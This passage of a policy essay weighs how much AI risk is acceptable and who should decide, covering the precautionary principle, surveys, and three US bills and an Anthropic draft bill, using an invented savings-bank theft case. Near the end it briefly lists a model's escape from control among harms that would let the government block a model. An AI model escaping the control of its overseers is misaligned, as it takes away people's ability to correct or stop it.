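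Regulators sometimes treat one large accident as worse than many small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people. For an accident that kills 10 × N people, it divides that chance by N², so an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times less likely. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the formula would allow a yearly chance of about 1 in 64 billion trillion. No test or argument could show that any AI model's risk was that low, so a developer would have to show that its model couldn't cause extinction at all.

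The precautionary principle applies when nobody can establish the probability of harm. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could not leave out package B merely because nobody had proved that it works, but B would still have to be cost-effective. Under stronger versions, whoever introduces a technology must first prove it safe. The invented model would fail that test with any of the packages, since even A and B together leave a 0.4% yearly chance of the theft.

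Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing without a technology is risky too. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it means people die of diseases it would have cured. Suppose a year's delay causes a million such deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay still prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. It might well do so if the year produced successful safety research, but not if less careful developers simply caught up. The disagreement is therefore more about what developers and governments would do with the time than about precaution.

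Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He cited AI's benefits and the risk that authoritarian states might build it first. But he does want to slow development down, and one of his suggestions is a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Representative Greg Casar, who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, thinks slowing down isn't enough.

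People also stand to gain different amounts from going ahead. A patient with a fatal illness might accept a substantial chance of catastrophe in return for an early cure, while the parents of a healthy child might refuse even a small one. Neither is being unreasonable, but because they share the risk, somebody has to choose one level for both.

### Who may choose the level

At present, it is mostly AI companies that decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list some of the judgments involved, including how much a human life is worth, how much future generations matter, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds.

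Technical knowledge can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Britain accepts a chance of one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, 1,000 times the level that Switzerland considers unacceptable for tunnels and fixed installations. Some of this difference may come from the activities themselves, but much of it must reflect different views about how much safety is worth.

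The usual case for public authority is that most people at risk have some say in their government's decisions but none in a company's. Public authorities also don't profit from releasing an AI model. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) compare AI with food and medicines, where companies may not be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They object that Google alone decided where to put its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, whether its Gemini model had crossed it, and what to do next. They want universities and civil society to help governments set such thresholds, and they doubt the independence of industry groups that get nearly all their funding from the leading developers.

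A government's authority has limits as well. Americans can vote out officials who accept too much risk, but people in Kenya can't, even though a theft made possible by an American model may ruin them. A government that has the right to decide may also decide badly. An elected government might knowingly leave the savings bank's customers exposed because 50 million users have more votes.

Developers can answer that they know better than any official what a model can do, how customers use it and which safeguards fail, and that a regulator without this knowledge might set a limit that is impossible to meet or has little to do with the real danger. This is a good reason to consult developers, and perhaps to let them propose how to measure compliance. But their knowledge is about how much risk remains, not how much the public should have to accept. An engineer may know better than anyone that package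 A leaves a 1% chance of the theft, but have no special insight into whether 1% is fair to the people who would lose their savings.

Governments can also acquire much of the missing knowledge. Amodei himself has proposed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" inside companies. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has suggested something similar for EU safety teams.

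Access may not be enough, though, because developers don't have to disclose which parts of a safety claim depend on their own choices. Martino Lena argues that such a claim contains decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. For example, a report that testers found no way past package A means little unless readers know that the testers stopped after two weeks and why. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without prescribing how developers should make them.

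### Policy choices presented as technical ones

Public regulators can hide value judgments too. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski argues that describing AI's harms as "risks" is a choice with consequences. Regulators who think in terms of risk usually assume that people will adopt the technology, so they try to fix it rather than ask whether anyone should use it at all. They tend to overlook harms that are hard to measure and the people who suffer them, often members of marginalised groups. They can also present policy decisions as technical ones.

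In the savings-bank case, an official report might state that the model's expected loss is $5 million a year, that its benefits are $100 million, and that the residual risk is therefore acceptable. Both figures are correct, but the conclusion also depends on a decision that 5,000 people may bear the whole risk for everyone else's benefit. A reader might never learn that anyone had made that decision.

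Kaminski's article dates from 2023 and mostly discusses systems such as hiring tools and self-driving cars. Its point about adoption applies less to recent proposals that would let officials block a frontier model outright, but its point about hidden choices applies at least as strongly, since few outsiders can check a technical argument about a frontier model. Neither point means regulators should avoid numbers, because an official who didn't have to give one could accept the same 1% chance and call it "low".

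One remedy is to make the choice in public. Kaminski distinguishes several kinds of risk regulation, including one that is heavily quantitative and another that serves as democratic oversight. The US National Environmental Policy Act is an example of the second, because it makes federal agencies study and disclose the environmental effects of their plans. For AI, a regulator could publish who bears the risk and who gains, propose a limit, and answer objections before adopting it. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals.

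### What the public would accept

Most survey questions about AI concern regulation or the speed of development, so the answers are little help in judging how much risk people would accept. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This is good evidence that people don't want things to stay as they are. But someone who would tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a large theft could have given the same answer as someone who would tolerate none.

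In autumn 2025, a poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The question did not define "proven safe", and the 64% includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban.

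A more useful question would specify a risk and a benefit. In their 1978 study in Oregon, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many times safer each technology would have to be before its risk was acceptable. Pollsters could ask the same about AI, or ask whether people would accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $100,000 in return for a $2 benefit. They would have to interpret the answers carefully, because people find it hard to tell one in a million from one in ten million. The choice of sample would also matter. In the savings-bank case, almost everyone in a national sample would gain from the model and risk nothing.

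### Who would decide under the three bills

Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would move some of these decisions from companies to the government. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who tests the models | Who decides what is safe enough |
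| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government, which sets safety standards that models must meet |

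Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act gives companies the most discretion. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that under the original version of July 2026, developers would write their own plans for managing severe risks. Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still has no binding federal safety standards. In the invented case, the developer would be the first to decide whether package A was enough. Officials could overrule it by blocking the model, but they wouldn't have told it in advance what level of risk to meet.

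Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a developer couldn't release a model until a regulator approved it, so a public official would have to accept the remaining risk and answer for it. In October, Schiff said the "self-policing moral authority argument" wasn't sufficient, because companies have a profit motive and careful ones risk falling behind (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

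The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would give the government the most control. Officials would test models before companies used them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, could also require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, which would answer part of Kaminski's complaint that regulators take a technology's adoption for granted. They see the timetable as the bill's biggest problem, because the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

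None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so the federal government wouldn't make the final decision. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A state whose voters wanted less risk could demand package B after federal officials had accepted A. Since a developer can't easily offer a less guarded model in one state than in another, the most cautious large state might set the level of protection for the whole country.

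Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give officials much less discretion. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would review each large developer, but the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. A judge is independent of both the company and the regulator, and a written threshold protects developers from arbitrary decisions. But the $500 million theft is only half the required size, so federal officials couldn't block the invented model over the theft even if the developer released the model with no safeguards.
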